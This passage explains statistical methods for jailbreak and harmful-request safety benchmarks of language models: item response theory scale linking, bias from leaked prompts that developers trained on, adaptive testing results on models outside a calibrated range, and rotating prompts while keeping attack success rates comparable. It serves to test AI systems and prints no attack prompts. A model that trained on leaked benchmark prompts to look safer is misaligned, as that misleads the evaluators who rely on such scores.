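In the one-parameter item response model, each calibration can set its own zero point, so the two scales differ by a constant. The tester estimates it from the shared prompts:

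$$B = \bar b_{\text{old}} - \bar b_{\text{new}},$$

where $\bar b_{\text{old}}$ and $\bar b_{\text{new}}$ are their average difficulties in the old and new calibrations. Suppose each calibration sets its own models' average ability to 0, and the shared prompts have an average difficulty of 0.5 on the old scale and −0.3 on the new one. The new models are then 0.8 units safer on average, and adding 0.8 to every new ability and difficulty puts both groups on the old scale. In a two-parameter model, the tester also has to match the size of the units.

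Leaked prompts can bias the link. If a quarter of the shared prompts look two units easier because developers trained on them, $B$ rises by 0.5, and every new model, including those that never saw the prompts, looks 0.5 units safer than it should compared with the old ones. Testers should compare each prompt's old and new difficulties and drop any prompt that has moved much more than the rest.

AI testers can also link tests by running the same models on each one. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* notes that every model can answer every item, which is rarely practical with people. This linking works as long as the older models remain available in their original form.

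In *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026) combined the two approaches. They estimated the difficulty of 293 harmful-request prompts, plain and disguised, by collecting 40 responses to each prompt from each of nine reference models. To score a new model, they kept those difficulties fixed and ran an adaptive test. If the model fell outside the range of the reference models, they searched for about 50 prompts that it refused roughly half the time, then ran those prompts on the reference models to place them on the existing scale. At 40 responses per model per prompt, this last step takes about 18,000 responses.

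Five new models came from families not represented among the reference models. Three of the five had abilities above the reference models' range of −0.76 to 1.05.

| New model | Adaptive test | All 293 prompts | Adaptive test plus new prompts | All 293 plus new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.1 8B | 0.14 | 0.30 | not needed | not needed |
| OLMo 3 7B | 1.12 | 1.02 | not needed | not needed |
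| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 2.11 | 1.78 | 2.01 | 1.79 |
| Phi-4 | 2.76 | 2.19 | 2.80 | 2.26 |
| Falcon-H1R 7B | 4.91 | 3.60 | 3.12 | 3.28 |

The adaptive test's ability estimates differed from the full-set estimates by an average of 0.13 units inside the range and 0.74 outside it. For a prompt that a model refuses half the time, an error of 0.74 is the difference between a 50% and a 68% refusal rate. The test still ranked all five models correctly, though they were far enough apart to make this fairly easy.

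Adding new prompts helped most with Falcon, the model furthest outside the calibrated range. The gap between its two estimates fell from 1.31 to 0.16, while Phi-4's gap hardly changed. Falcon's full-set estimate also fell from 3.60 to 3.28, a change about ten times the reported standard error of 0.03. That standard error is calculated as if the prompt difficulties were known exactly, so it is far too small for a model outside the calibrated range.

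A prompt's difficulty also depends on which reference models are used. When Wang and colleagues left out one reference model at a time, the difficulty of the typical harmful-request prompt shifted by 0.12 units, and one prompt in twenty shifted by more than 0.44. The order of the prompts hardly changed, with a rank correlation of at least 0.992. A link based on a handful of shared prompts could be noticeably off, but these shifts would mostly average out over several dozen prompts.

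### Replacing prompts a few at a time

*Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) proposes updating security benchmarks like the basket of goods in a consumer price index, so that the tasks continue to reflect real systems and threats. For a jailbreak test, this would mean retiring some private prompts at each release and adding others based on recent attacks.

Faster rotation limits leakage but makes it harder to compare new models with old ones. If a tester replaces 200 of 300 prompts, a direct comparison with a model that is no longer available can use only the remaining 100. Under the earlier assumptions, the chance of ranking a model with a 10% ASR and one with a 15% ASR in the wrong order then rises from 0.5% to about 7%. Testers can avoid this by running older models on the new prompts while those models are still available.

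Maple and colleagues plan to keep plain seed prompts as a stable reference across attacks and releases. They report each system's resilience gap, its ASR under attack minus its ASR on the plain seeds. A stronger set of attacks would still widen the gaps, so comparing one release with the next requires running some systems on both sets of attacks.

The calibration models need updating too. A tester can add recent models, re-estimate the prompt parameters and choose the subset again. It is time to do this when many new models refuse every selected prompt, or when new models start to fall outside the calibrated range, as three of Wang and colleagues' five did.

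Including some randomly drawn prompts in every subset lets the tester check whether the selected prompts still work without relying on the old calibration. The tester uses the selected prompts to predict a new model's ASR on the full set, then compares the prediction with the model's raw ASR on the random prompts. With 100 random prompts and a true ASR of 10%, the raw ASR has a margin of error of 5.9 points, so testing one model can reveal only a large prediction error. Averaging the differences over ten new models narrows the margin to about 4.4 points if the models share the same prompts and their outcomes correlate at 0.5. Drawing a separate 100 prompts for each model would narrow it to 1.9 points but make those prompts less useful for ranking the models.

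The random prompts need to come from a pool that the tester keeps up to date. If the pool contains only old attacks that every new model refuses, the selected and random parts will both show an ASR near zero, and their agreement will not be evidence about newer attacks.
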